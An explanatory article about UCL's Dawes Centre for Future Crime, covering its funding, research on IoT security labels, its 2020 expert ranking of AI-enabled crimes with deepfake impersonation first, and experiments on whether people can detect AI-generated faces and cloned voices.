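# UCL's Dawes Centre for Future Crime and its ranking of AI-enabled crimes

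## What is the Dawes Centre for Future Crime, and how does it work?

The Dawes Centre for Future Crime is a research centre at University College London (UCL). Its researchers study how new technologies and social changes create opportunities for crime, and look for ways to close those opportunities before many offenders have found them. People outside criminology mostly know the centre for a 2020 paper that ranked crimes involving artificial intelligence (AI) by how much concern they deserve. UCL researchers have also tested whether people can recognise deepfakes, which are images, videos or voice recordings that AI has generated or altered to appear real. The centre brought an existing approach to its work on AI, and it applies the same approach to other subjects, such as door locks and cryptocurrencies.

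### Crime science and the crime harvest

The centre belongs to UCL's Department of Security and Crime Science. Crime science is the study of how people commit crimes and how to prevent them, rather than of who commits them and why. To prevent bicycle thefts, for example, a crime scientist would look at the locks, the racks and the time of day before asking about the thieves' upbringing. This work began at UCL in 2001, when a public appeal raised £1.2 million for the Jill Dando Institute, named after a murdered television presenter. A full department followed in 2009. It is part of the engineering faculty, and UCL's *Unit-level environment template (REF5b)*, which the university wrote for the UK's 2021 assessment of research, presents that as a strategic choice. The choice makes sense because, if opportunity matters as much as motive, the people who design products can prevent crime too.

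The same reasoning explains the interest in the future. When a company brings out a new product, its designers mostly care whether it works and will sell. Offenders then find ways to exploit it. Crime scientists call the wave of offending that follows a new technology released without adequate protection a "crime harvest". Cars are one example. Thieves in Britain stole them in huge numbers until the early 1990s, and thefts fell steeply as manufacturers fitted better locks and electronic immobilisers.

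The centre tries to act before new kinds of crime become widespread. Its staff practise horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of future threats or opportunities. A crime nobody has yet committed leaves no police records and no victims to survey, so researchers have to work from laboratory demonstrations, a few early cases and the judgement of experts, and their results can't be more reliable than those sources.

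### Staff and money

According to UCL, the centre opened in 2017 and the Dawes Trust, a British charity, provided an original grant of £3.7 million, which the university matched. The Home Office Science Advisory Council's *Member Biographies* lists Shane Johnson as director from 2016, so the appointment presumably came before the opening. Johnson studies where and when crimes cluster, how to design crime out of products and places, and what works to reduce it. Johnson also co-chairs the council, a group of outside scientists who advise the UK's interior ministry. This role gives Johnson access to the officials responsible for policing, but it doesn't show that anyone acted on the centre's findings. The deputy director is Lorenzo Pasculli, whose interests include how laws unintentionally encourage crime, according to *Lorenzo Pasculli*, a profile from the European Institute of Public Administration.

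Much of the centre's money has gone to people outside it. UCL said in its 2021 submission that the centre paid for four full PhD scholarships a year and for research projects across UCL and other universities. Its grants had gone to civil engineers, medical physicists and biochemical engineers. The centre had also bought servers for collecting data from the web and for machine learning. It is probably closer to a small funding body with a research group attached than to a large laboratory.

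The Dawes Trust came out of the will of Christopher John Dawes, who died in March 1999 and left money for "the fighting of crime including organised crime". Russell Webster, in *Charitable Trust funding in the justice sector*, summarised a review that the trustees commissioned as the Trust neared its end. Between 2011 and 2026, the Trust made 109 grants, worth over £28 million, to 39 organisations and 14 individual PhD students. The centre's founding grant was about 13% of that total. Webster counts the centre among the research bodies that the Trust was instrumental in establishing.

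The trustees worked informally and had no application form. People brought them ideas, and if the trustees liked an idea, they asked for a full proposal and then questioned the applicants in person. Over the years they came to favour research that could change policy, work that other funders found too sensitive, and work on emerging crimes such as online fraud, so a centre for future crime suited them well.

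The Dawes Trust's trustees also meant to spend all of its money. In January 2023 they confirmed that they would wind the Trust up in 2026, and its *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* for the year to June 2025 show the last payments. The centre was due £200,000 by 30 June 2026, plus £50,000 and £37,233 for the "Dawes Centre Kite Mark Scheme" (a kitemark is a British seal of product quality), a total of £287,233. The trustees listed no donations payable after 30 June 2026, and when they signed the accounts in April 2026 they no longer considered the Trust a going concern.

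The £200,000 looks like a single late instalment. The Dawes Trust (2024) had already listed the same sum for the centre as due by June 2025, and in the following year the trustees approved only £50,000 of new money for it. Neither the accounts nor Webster's summary gives a total for the Trust's payments to the centre.

The accounts also contain nothing on how the centre will support itself from now on, but a donor's accounts would not normally cover a beneficiary's plans, so little can be inferred from the omission. The founding donor's scheduled payments have certainly ended, but UCL provided half of the founding money, and Johnson's research has had other sponsors, including two of the UK's public research councils. The Home Office Science Advisory Council still listed Johnson as the centre's director in biographies dating from January 2026 or later.

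### How a project runs

The centre usually begins its work on a new technology with a scoping project. Researchers review the literature for crimes that people have committed with the technology or could plausibly commit. They then ask experts about these crimes in a survey or a workshop. They use the answers to compile a catalogue of possible crimes and countermeasures, which they summarise in a briefing for policymakers.

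The workshop often takes the form of a sandpit, a residential event where invited people from different fields work on a problem together. According to UCL, Johnson's centre and a sister centre were running one- or two-day sandpits every two or three months, with guests from industry, charities, universities, government and the police. About 300 people took part between 2017 and the 2021 submission. They discussed how a technology might be misused and what ethical problems that raised, and outlined follow-up research. The sandpit for a recent project on social robots, machines built to interact with people, took place in December 2024. Other projects have covered biotechnology, cryptocurrencies, connected and self-driving vehicles, and smart cities.

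There is a good case for this approach because detectives know what fraudsters actually do, engineers know which fixes are cheap, and the two don't often meet. But the organisers choose the participants, whose experience limits what can get into the catalogue. A day of discussion also produces only a list of crimes that informed people find plausible, without showing how often those crimes will happen.

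A policy unit in a neighbouring UCL department helps with the briefings. By the time of the submission, it had worked on briefs about AI-enabled crime, cryptocurrencies and counterfeit goods. The journal *Crime Science*, which published the 2020 ranking, also has ties to UCL. All three of its successive editors since its founding in 2012 came from Johnson's department. That isn't scandalous in a small field, and it doesn't show that the reviewing was lax, but it is relevant when the ranking is described as peer-reviewed.

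### Connected devices

The centre's most extensive work outside AI concerns the Internet of Things (IoT), everyday devices such as cameras, locks and toys that connect to the internet. As well as compiling a catalogue, the researchers collected their own data.

In *Cybersecurity Labeling for Consumers*, a submission to the US standards agency NIST, Johnson and Blythe describe a programme that ran from 2017 to 2019. They began by systematically reviewing academic and media reports for crimes that offenders had committed, or plausibly could commit, with insecure devices. The crimes included burglary, stalking and political repression by states. For instance, a burglar might read a smart meter's data to learn when a house is empty, or open a connected lock remotely.

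Members of the same department, including Johnson, have since updated that review. *A Systematic Review on Crimes facilitated by Consumer Internet of Things Devices* (Brown, Tuptuk and colleagues, 2025) searched six databases for work published since 2012 and kept 543 papers from 12,705 hits. It also graded the evidence, which helps readers judge how far to trust forecasts of this kind. Of the 253 papers about attacks, 112 reported laboratory experiments, 51 reported simulations, and 85 relied on speculation, mostly by groups of experts. Only five demonstrated an attack on real consumer systems, and a researcher's demonstration is not a crime. The literature is therefore strong on how offenders could use these devices but has very little on actual offending.

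For the next study, Blythe, Johnson and a colleague examined what a careful shopper could find out about device security. They compiled a database of 270 devices from 220 manufacturers and checked the manuals and support pages against the government's code of practice for device security. Johnson and Blythe report that none of the devices came with information about how long the maker would supply security updates. The materials discussed Wi-Fi encryption for 20% of the devices and privacy features for 10%. Buyers had almost no way to tell which camera was safer, so manufacturers had no way to get credit for spending money on security.

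A label on the box might fix that, if shoppers paid attention to it. In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*, Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020) recruited 3,000 UK adults online and excluded 82 who failed attention checks. The rest made ten on-screen shopping choices for each of two products, drawn from a security camera, a smart TV, a thermostat and a wearable. Each choice offered three versions that differed in price, functions and whether they carried a label, plus the option of buying nothing. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of seven labels. The table gives the average effect as an odds ratio, so a value of 3 means the label tripled the odds of someone choosing the product, other things being equal. The last column gives participants' estimate of the chance that someone could hack a device with that label.

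| Label | Odds ratio | Estimated chance of hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Information: long support, no data sharing, security icon | 5.46 | 49% |
| Information: long support, no data sharing | 5.21 | 51% |
| Grade A | 3.56 | 43% |
| "Secured by Design" seal of approval | 3.09 | 44% |
| Grade D | 2.22 | 58% |
| Information: short support, shares data | 2.09 | 55% |
| Grade G | 0.84 | 63% |

Premium functions still influenced choices more, with an average odds ratio of 11.8. But judging by their choices, participants would pay about £42 extra for the best label on a £100 camera and about £91 extra for it on a £351 television. The last column shows that they did not take any label as a guarantee.

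In the lower half of the table, even a label announcing a short support period and data sharing with third parties doubled the odds of a sale compared with no label. Under a voluntary scheme, the maker of a mediocre device might therefore benefit from labelling it. Johnson and colleagues also note that the purchases were hypothetical, and that people don't always do in a shop what they say they would do in a survey. They warned participants about that tendency beforehand, which may have reduced it.

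It is also unclear which label design works best. Caven, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 500 people for *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels* (2024). Participants at first expected the more detailed labels to be more useful, but moved towards the simpler ones after using the labels to compare products. People consulted in Johnson and Blythe's workshops raised a problem that no design solves. A device that is secure today may not be next month, whereas the calories in a biscuit don't change.

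### The 2022 Act

The UK has since passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, which lets ministers set security requirements for connectable consumer products. The first requirements took effect in April 2024. Manufacturers may no longer give every unit the same default password. They must also publish a point of contact for people who discover security flaws and state the minimum time a product will receive security updates.

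That last duty closely matches the manuals study, whose researchers had found no such statement for any of their 270 devices, but the order of events suggests that the study did not produce the duty. The UK government published its code of practice in October 2018, and its *Impact Assessment* (2021) shows that ministers meant to base the law on the code's top three guidelines. The manuals study came out in 2019 and used the same code as its yardstick, so some of the agreement between the study and the Act was there from the start. The label experiment also drew on government work, taking its items on internet connection and support period from a 2018 report by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which was then in charge of the policy.

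Johnson and Blythe worked with DCMS on their programme, and in 2018 they wrote a review of labelling schemes, which the department published. UCL makes a larger claim in *Digital technologies for societal security*, a case study for the 2021 research assessment, where it credits Johnson's team with "a fundamental impact on UK policy". Universities write these case studies to earn a better score, so the supporting evidence matters, but the published version has a passage removed directly after the claim. The next example is from Canada, where official reports discussed the team's publications at length.

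Other people at UCL have a more direct connection to the code. The case study names three academics from the neighbouring department of science and public policy, Irina Brass, Madeline Carr and Leonie Tanczer, who sat on the DCMS expert group and used their research to inform it. *The UK Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security*, by Datta Burton, Tanczer and colleagues, records that DCMS later commissioned evidence from that department too, for turning the code into law.

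The Dawes Centre's most distinctive evidence was on labelling, so that is the best place to look for an effect. The UK government's *Consultation on the Government's regulatory proposals regarding consumer Internet of Things security* included an option under which retailers could sell only labelled products. Ministers decided against it, and DCMS later referred readers to its 2019 consultation report for the reasons. The law that followed set a minimum standard but did not require a label. The department that prepared the law listened to the centre's researchers but turned down the measure that their experiment most directly supported.

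## How were AI-enabled crimes ranked, and what came out on top?

*AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues, 2020) reports the ranking, which came from one of the scoping projects that the centre funds. Of about 20 crimes, the most worrying was audio/video impersonation, the paper's term for crimes in which someone uses a deepfake to pose as another person. How much that first place means depends on who rated the crimes and how the researchers turned sheets of sticky notes into one score per crime.

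### Collecting the crimes

The researchers first collected real or predicted examples of links between AI and crime from academic papers, the news, fiction and popular culture. They used fiction and popular culture as a guide to current anxieties. The examples included crimes that defeat an AI system, such as fooling a face lock, and uses of AI to commit or prevent crime. The researchers also tagged the examples by technology or weakness, and used these categories to create four themes for the workshop that followed: patterns and predictions; fake content; snooping, biometrics and beating AI; and autonomous vehicles, robots and software.

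Fiction is an odd source for a threat assessment, and an Oxford team had recently been much stricter about what to include. In *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, King, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) searched five academic databases using the crime areas in a standard reference book for English criminal lawyers. They kept only acts that had happened or probably would happen with existing technology, that needed AI, and that were already crimes in domestic law. This left five areas: financial markets and commerce, drugs, offences against the person, sexual offences, and theft and fraud. They described the threats in each area but did not rank them.

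Caldwell's team looked up to 15 years ahead and included acts that were still legal, because the law could adapt. The Oxford filters would probably have removed at least two entries from their list. Much AI-authored fake news is legal, and "snake oil", the sale of bogus AI products, needs no working AI. But King and colleagues could find only what academics had already written about, and nine of their crime areas, including public order and motor vehicle offences, produced no significant results. Broader criteria make sense when looking 15 years ahead, though they give more influence to people's current worries. The workshop's list also has gaps. For example, it has no heading for sexual offences.

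### Two days of sorting

The workshop took place in February 2019. The organisers invited 31 delegates: 14 academics, 7 people from the private sector and 10 from the public sector. Most worked in Britain, and three came from Poland. The public bodies included the Home Office, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. No victims' charity or social media company is among the organisations named in the paper.

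The organisers divided the delegates into six groups, each with a mix of sectors. Every themed session opened with a briefing on the technology and some examples of possible crimes. The groups then rated those crimes, plus any they thought of themselves, on four dimensions:

- Harm is damage to victims or to society, including terror.
- Criminal profit is how far the offender achieves their aim, which may be money but may also be terror or a ruined reputation.
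- Achievability is how feasible the crime would be, given the available technology and the difficulty of the data collection or engineering.
- Defeatability is how hard the crime is to prevent, detect or make unprofitable. Despite the name, a high score means hard to defeat. A crime that a company such as Google could quietly block would score low, and one that required every computer user to have a biometric scanner would score high.

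The groups had to rate each dimension separately and judge harm as if the crime had succeeded. A far-fetched crime could therefore get a top score for harm, and its achievability score would count against it later.

Delegates rated the crimes using a simple form of q-sorting, which means ranking items by placing them on a grid with few places at the extremes and many in the middle. Each group had one grid per dimension, with 16 squares in columns of 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Delegates wrote each crime on a sticky note and placed it on the grid, with the least worrying on the left and the most worrying on the right, and could move the notes as new crimes came up. The filled-in grid pictured in *AI-enabled future crime* has made-up scores. The method suits a long list because people can usually pick out the best and worst items but waste time ordering those in between.

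The grid also limited how groups could answer. A group that thought every crime was dreadful still had to put six of them on the mild side, so the scores only compare the crimes with one another. The grid had 16 squares, but the researchers ended up scoring 18 crimes. Unless delegates squeezed in extra notes, either some groups left some crimes out or the organisers used fresh grids for different sessions. In both cases, a crime's position depended partly on which others were on the same grid.

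Each group also had to agree on its placements, so the ranking reflects the opinions of at most six groups rather than 31 people, and a persuasive delegate could sway a whole group. *BAKE*, a framework for spotting criminal uses of biotechnology products, describes a standard alternative called the Delphi method. It avoids some of these problems by surveying experts in repeated rounds and showing them the combined answers in between.

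Four months later, the centre itself used a different rating method at a sandpit on cryptocurrency fraud. Trozze, Kamps and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptocurrencies and future financial crime*, had participants rate five problems on almost the same four dimensions, but individually, by phone, on scales from 1 to 7, and record how certain they were. Participants judged pump-and-dump schemes, in which fraudsters talk up a coin's price and then sell, to be among the most profitable and feasible of the five and also the least harmful, a contrast that a single combined score would have hidden.

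### From sticky notes to a score

Caldwell's team did combine the scores. They gave the columns values from −3 on the left to +3 on the right. They merged crimes that they considered close enough, such as "drone swarms" and "autonomous attack drones", and used the mean rank. Next they averaged each crime's ranks across the groups and standardised the results within each dimension. In other words, they rescaled them so that the average crime scored 0 and the standard deviation was 1. Each crime then had four numbers, which they turned into a threat severity score:

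threat severity = min[achievability + defeatability, harm + profit]

The first sum stands for the likelihood that offenders could carry out the crime successfully, and the second for its impact. Because the formula takes the lower of the two, a crime needs both to rank high. The two crimes in this table are invented:

| | Harm + profit | Achievability + defeatability | Threat severity | Simple total |
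|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime A | 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1 | 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| Crime B | 2.0 + 1.5 = 3.5 | −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 | 0 | 3.5 |

Adding the scores would have put crimes A and B close together. The formula makes crime A far more worrying, which seems right, because crime B would be terrible but is no more likely to succeed than the average crime on the list. Risk assessors often multiply likelihood by impact, but that would not work with standardised scores, because multiplying two negative scores gives a positive one.

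The additions inside the formula are harder to defend, because they let a crime that almost nobody could commit make up the lost points by being almost impossible to stop. Profit arguably belongs under likelihood rather than impact, since what an offender stands to gain affects how many people will want to try. In a terrorist attack, the terror also counts as both harm and profit. Caldwell and colleagues conceded that they did not know how to weight the four dimensions and described their approach as "only broadly indicative".

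Standardising also gives a dimension on which the groups disagreed as much weight as one on which they agreed. If the groups disagreed about profit, for example, their averages would bunch together near the middle, and the rescaling would stretch them out again. The paper's chart of harm and profit against difficulty of defeat has error bars for the spread between groups, but the researchers had too little data to analyse the disagreements in detail. They also did not publish the ratings, so an outsider can't rerun the calculation with profit moved to the other side, or with the drone crimes left separate.

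Finally, the researchers sorted the crimes into eight levels, again roughly in a bell curve, to avoid false precision. They discuss the results in three broader groups of high, medium and low concern.

### The six crimes of high concern

The paper describes the ratings of the top six in words, which this table condenses.

| Crime | Harm | Profit | Achievability | Defeatability (high = hard to stop) |
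|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio/video impersonation | High | High, but its lowest score | High | High |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | High | Moderate | High | Low |
| Tailored phishing | Just above average | High | High | High |
| Disrupting AI-controlled systems | High | High | Lower | High |
| Large-scale blackmail | Average | High | Fairly low | High |
| AI-authored fake news | Above average | Below average | Above average | Above average |

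Delegates could think of many uses for audio/video impersonation. A fraudster might appear on a video call as an elderly couple's child and ask for money, or use a copied voice to gain access to a secure system. Someone else might fake footage of a politician behaving badly. *AI enabled future crime* (Greatrix, 2020), a summary for the Police Foundation, mentions cases in Mexico where actors had already carried out a low-tech version of the family fraud by playing the relatives. Profit was the lowest of the four scores because the easiest targets are individuals rather than institutions, and because the effect of fakes aimed at society as a whole was uncertain.

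The researchers thought these crimes would be difficult to stop. Detection software had had some success, but they doubted it would last, and fakes could spread by too many uncontrolled routes. They concluded that changes in public behaviour might be the only effective defence. But people who learn to distrust video will distrust genuine video too, and a politician caught on camera can then call the recording a fake. The researchers counted this loss of trust as an indirect harm of the crime. Their argument also assumes that people can learn to be suspicious of the right things, which the workshop did not test.

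Impersonation had another advantage in the ranking because its heading covers so many different crimes. Delegates could think of political footage when they rated harm and of a scripted fake video when they rated achievability, even if no single crime was both as harmful and as achievable. "Burglar bots", small robots that get in through a letterbox or cat flap, were too specific a category to allow this. Caldwell and colleagues acknowledged that comparison was difficult because the crimes varied a lot in scale and specificity. Its breadth probably helped impersonation rank first, though without the ratings it's impossible to say by how much.

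Tailored phishing was the only other crime in the top six to score above average on every criterion. Most phishers send the same message to huge numbers of people and rely on the few who respond. Researching one target works better but takes time. AI could research every target and try out different wordings with almost no extra effort. Tailored phishing scored only just above average for harm because the aim is usually money.

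The rating for attacks with driverless vehicles is the most puzzling. Delegates rated the crime highly achievable, even though fully driverless cars were not yet available and the researchers wrote that attackers would have to override the safety systems, which takes more skill than driving. Terrorists had driven vehicles into crowds in Nice, Berlin, London, Barcelona and New York in 2016 and 2017, so the danger was fresh in people's minds. With driverless vehicles, one attacker could carry out several attacks without recruiting drivers. Delegates thought the crime relatively easy to stop, because the barriers that protect crowds from ordinary vehicles would also work against driverless ones.

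Two crimes reached the top group despite doubts about whether offenders could carry them out. Disrupting an AI system that runs a power grid or a food supply chain would usually require inside knowledge or access, but complex systems are hard to defend completely, and small deliberate changes to their inputs can make them fail. Large-scale blackmail would involve searching people's emails, social media or browsing histories for weak points and writing each person a tailored threat. Offenders would need a lot of data and several AI techniques working together. Delegates thought it would be hard to stop because, as with ordinary blackmail, victims don't want to come forward. The formula allowed the difficulty of stopping both crimes to offset the difficulty of committing them.

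AI-authored fake news scored below average for profit because it is difficult to make money from, but delegates feared its effect on elections. They also thought it hard to stop, partly because the line between real and fake news is vague. They rated it highly achievable, and a news story that broke during the workshop may have influenced that score. *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019) reported on 15 February that new software, OpenAI's GPT-2, could write endless coherent prose. Caldwell and colleagues cite the story as support for the high rating.

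### The medium and low groups

The eight crimes of medium concern were:

- military robots in criminal hands
- snake oil
- data poisoning, or corrupting the data from which an AI system learns
- learning-based cyber attacks
- autonomous attack drones
- online eviction, or cutting someone off from essential online services
- tricking face recognition
- market bombing, or using patterns of trades to damage a competitor, a currency or the economy

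The low group contained bias exploitation (taking advantage of an algorithm's existing biases, for instance to push propaganda up a list of recommendations), burglar bots, evading AI detection, AI-authored fake reviews, AI-assisted stalking and forgery.

With the top six, that makes 20 crimes. Greatrix also counted 20, but the abstract and the description of the scoring give 18. Perhaps the researchers split or merged a couple of headings late on. The mismatch doesn't affect first place, but it suggests that the boundaries between crimes were fairly fluid.

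Forgery, meaning fake art or music sold under someone else's name, came last. In 2019 AI could imitate a great painter's broad visual style in a digital image but could not produce a physical canvas that would fool an auction house. The art world also has centuries of practice at catching forgers.

Stalking's low harm rating is more troubling. The researchers stressed that stalking can be extremely damaging, and that delegates rated its harm as low only because each offence concerns one person, with "no meaningful scope for operating at scale". Large-scale blackmail is also directed mainly at individuals, which lowered its harm score too, but only to average. AI would let a blackmailer threaten many people at once, and it's not obvious why it couldn't also multiply stalking victims by making tracking easy enough for any jealous partner. The researchers linked the stalking heading to a news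 story about an app that let Saudi men track women, a problem that is hard to describe as limited to single individuals.

The workshop's stalking heading also combined tracking and gaslighting, which the public sees very differently. Voce, Voce and Morgan (2026), in *Perceived risk of victimisation by artificial intelligence enabled crimes*, analysed a 2024 survey in which 6,292 Australian internet users considered 18 misuses of AI. Location tracking came first, with 45.5% expecting someone to use it against them or a person they knew. The use of smart home devices to confuse, terrorise or gaslight someone came last, at 28.1%. The survey doesn't prove the workshop delegates wrong, because respondents were judging their own exposure while the delegates were weighing harm across society, but it does suggest that different headings could have produced a different order.

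### What the ranking is good for

Caldwell and colleagues acknowledged that anxieties about election interference and disinformation had shaped the discussions, and that some of these concerns might turn out to be "transient or parochial". Their accounts of delegates' views come from the organisers' impressions rather than a systematic record. They defended the exercise as a useful snapshot to be read alongside other attempts, since nobody can produce a single correct answer to such a speculative question.

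That defence works best for the top and bottom of the list. A crime that scores high on all four dimensions will stay near the top under almost any weighting, so a different formula would do little to move impersonation, though a different set of delegates or a narrower category might. Forgery is similarly secure at the bottom because it scored low for both harm and likelihood of success. The order in the middle could change much more easily, so gaps such as the one between data poisoning and bias exploitation are not reliable.

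The ranking is also not a forecast of which crimes will be most common. In *The SUPA mechanisms of crime opportunity evolution*, a paper from the centre, Hammocks, Bowers and colleagues (2026) distinguish crimes from the opportunities for them, many of which offenders never take. They suggest that police records may be best for spotting new methods that are already gaining momentum, while exercises with experts may be better for identifying opportunities further off. The 2019 workshop was an exercise with experts.

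The researchers suggested that the most promising crimes to target are those that are very harmful but relatively easy to defeat, so a high rank is not necessarily a reason to spend money on a crime first. By that test, driverless vehicles and attack drones, which physical barriers can often stop, would come ahead of audio/video impersonation.

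## Can people tell deepfakes from real faces and voices?

Caldwell and colleagues thought that changes in public behaviour might be the only effective defence against audio/video impersonation. Such changes would be difficult if people can't tell when a face or voice is fake. UCL researchers tested whether people can, first with faces and then with voices. In both cases people did better than guessing but made many mistakes, and they have done worse in most experiments with newer fakes.

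### Faces

For *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022) recruited 280 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The *Journal of Cybersecurity* published the study in 2023. Johnson directs the Dawes Centre, but the paper's funding statement lists only an Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council grant that supports a doctoral training centre in cybersecurity at UCL.

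Each participant saw 20 faces, one at a time, drawn at random from 50 photographs and 50 fakes. The photographs came from a public collection of portraits from the website Flickr. The fakes came from StyleGAN2, an image generator trained on the same collection. The researchers used its output without correcting any flaws. Participants labelled each face as real or AI-generated, rated their confidence and explained their answer.

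The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group looked at 20 labelled fakes beforehand. Another read a list of ten tell-tale signs, such as mismatched earrings, strange clothing fabric and warped faces in the background. A third read the same list and saw reminders under every image. The control group ranked greeting messages instead, so that everyone had a task first.

| Group | Overall accuracy | Real faces labelled correctly | Fakes labelled correctly |
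|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 60% | 68% | 52% |
| Saw examples | 61% | 60% | 62% |
| Read advice | 64% | 66% | 62% |
| Read advice, with reminders | 64% | 60% | 69% |

Overall accuracy was 62%, against 50% for guessing. All four groups beat chance, with no statistically significant differences in overall accuracy between them. Advice with reminders helped people catch more fakes, but they also rejected more genuine photographs, so the help seems mostly to have made people more suspicious without much improving their ability to tell fakes from real photographs.

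The study could have missed a small benefit, because its sample was only large enough to detect moderate effects. Some of the advice was also more reliable than the rest. People who cited mismatched earrings were right about eight times for every mistake, whereas those who cited nonsensical accessories, the most popular sign, were wrong almost as often as they were right. But many fake faces don't have mismatched earrings, and a fraudster can retouch the ones that do or pick another image.

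A fraudster could do much better by picking a different image, because accuracy on individual images ranged from 30% to 85% and was below 50% for one image in five. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. It averaged 6.8 on a nine-point scale, and the more confident people were no more accurate than the others. The abstract slightly overstates this by describing confidence as unrelated to accuracy. People were a little more confident about the images they tended to get right, but the link was too weak to help them decide which faces to check.

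The conditions were also generous. Participants took 78 seconds per image on average and saw the faces much larger than a typical profile picture.

### Voices

In *Warning* (2023), Mai, Bray and colleagues tested 529 listeners on real and fake speech clips, 281 in English and 248 in Mandarin. Lewis Griffin, one of the ranking's four authors, also worked on this study. The real clips were recordings of one woman per language reading generic sentences. The researchers made fakes of the same sentences with VITS, a text-to-speech system trained on that woman's voice. Clips lasted 2 to 11 seconds.

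About half the listeners heard 20 clips one at a time and judged whether each was real. They identified 73% of the fakes and 68% of the real clips correctly, for an overall accuracy of 70%. The other listeners heard 20 pairs of clips, each containing the woman's recording of a sentence and a synthetic version of the same sentence, and picked out the fake 86% of the time. Comparison clearly helps, but someone who receives a suspicious call is unlikely to have a genuine recording of the same words.

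The researchers also played five labelled fakes to a random half of the listeners before the test. This raised their accuracy by about 4 percentage points on a scale that gave more credit for confident correct answers. Replaying clips or spending longer on the task didn't help. Listeners didn't improve during the test, perhaps because nobody told them which answers were right. Mandarin and English speakers did about equally well.

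Practice without feedback may have helped listeners so little because they gave the same kinds of reasons when they were wrong as when they were right. They mentioned pauses, intonation, pronunciation and speed, or simply said that a voice sounded natural or robotic. English speakers referred more to breathing, and Mandarin speakers to cadence and fluency.

Mai and colleagues then compared people with automated detectors. Their measure was roughly the chance that a random fake would get a more suspicious score than a random real clip, so guessing would score 50%. Individual listeners scored 74% without examples and 76% with them. Detectors trained on the same two voices scored 100%, but those trained on other recordings scored only 25%, because they often classified real clips as fake. Averaging many listeners' answers to each clip gave about 95%. Pooling answers could therefore help a fact-checker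 assess a suspicious recording, but it would be little use to someone answering a phone call.

### What a 73% detection rate means

*Deepfake speech is getting too good*, The Decoder's news report on the voice study, warned that one in four phone scams could succeed, based on the quarter of fakes that listeners missed. The experiment can't support that because nobody asked the listeners for money. A real target might refuse a request without doubting the voice, or fall for it because they weren't listening for a fake.

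The 73% also leaves out the false alarms. Listeners called 837 of the 2,598 real clips fake, a false-alarm rate of 32%. That matters much more when fakes are rare. Suppose someone receives 1,000 voice messages and 10 of them are fake, a share chosen only for illustration. At the rates in the experiment, they would catch about 7 of the fakes and wrongly reject about 319 of the 990 genuine messages. The chance that a rejected message really is fake would be:

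(0.01 × 0.73) / (0.01 × 0.73 + 0.99 × 0.32) ≈ 0.02

In the experiment, where about half the clips were fake, 69% of such alarms were correct. Here, about 2% would be correct, and nobody could keep treating a third of their genuine messages as fraud. Even with a false-alarm rate of 5%, there would be nearly seven false alarms for every fake caught.

People would probably mistake fewer real voices for fakes outside a study, because they are less suspicious when no researcher has told them to expect fakes. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) showed that these mistakes also depend on which other voices people hear. They played the same 40 human recordings to two groups of 50 listeners. Listeners called 19% of the human voices AI when the other voices were generic AI voices, and 38% when the others were clones of real people.

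Less suspicious people should also miss more fakes. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which participants answered questions about how likeable a video was before being asked whether the person in it was real. Their accuracy was 51%. In their own study, Groh and colleagues varied the share of fakes between 20% and 80% and found no significant effect on how well people told real from fake. This makes the fixed half-and-half split in the UCL studies somewhat less of a concern, although 20% is still far more than most people encounter in daily life.

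Neither UCL study tested the kind of impersonation the workshop delegates imagined, because the StyleGAN2 faces were of people who don't exist and the voices were those of strangers. Familiarity and context may help people detect fakes. In a study by Groh and colleagues that used speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, participants identified 72% of the fake videos with computer-generated speech and 83% of those with a voice actor. But few people know their bank manager's voice as well as a president's, so familiarity may help less when a criminal impersonates someone like a bank manager.

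### Newer faces

Untrained people are poor at detecting faces generated by StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, leaving out images with hats, glasses or other people in them. Ordinary participants caught only 31% of the fakes, while super-recognisers, people with exceptional ability to recognise faces, caught 41%.

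Other participants had about five minutes of training first. Gray's team showed them typical flaws, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, and gave them ten practice faces with feedback. After this training, ordinary participants caught 51% of the fakes and super-recognisers caught 64%.

Unlike the UCL researchers, Gray and colleagues concluded that training had made people better at telling real from fake, as well as more suspicious. They used a standard measure called d′, which compares the rate of correct detections with the rate of false alarms and is zero for someone who can't tell the difference. A negative score means that people found the fakes more convincing than the photographs. Ordinary participants rose from −0.49 to −0.07, so training only brought them close to guessing. Super-recognisers rose from almost zero to 0.74, so training them for specialist work is more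 promising than training the public to protect itself.

Feedback may explain why this training worked better than Bray's advice. But Gray's team recruited the trained and untrained participants as separate samples instead of randomly dividing one group, so the groups might have differed to begin with. Bray and colleagues had criticised an earlier training study for the same weakness. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, another 2025 experiment, randomly assigned its 184 participants, and its result was much closer to UCL's. The trained group scored only 2.79 percentage points higher than the control group, and training seemed to make people worse at recognising real faces.

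### Cloned voices

Mai's team made their clips with software that was already old, and cloning tools have improved since. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used the commercial service ElevenLabs to copy 220 speakers. Their 300 listeners detected 61% of the clones. Lavan and colleagues used the same service and found that listeners could barely tell clones from real people, whether or not the test also included generic AI voices.

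| Experiment | Fakes called AI | Real voices called AI | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues, single clips | 73% | 32% | 41 |
| Barrington and colleagues | 61% | 33% | 28 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and people only | 42% | 38% | 4 |
| Lavan and colleagues, with generic AI voices added | 30% | 28% | 2 |

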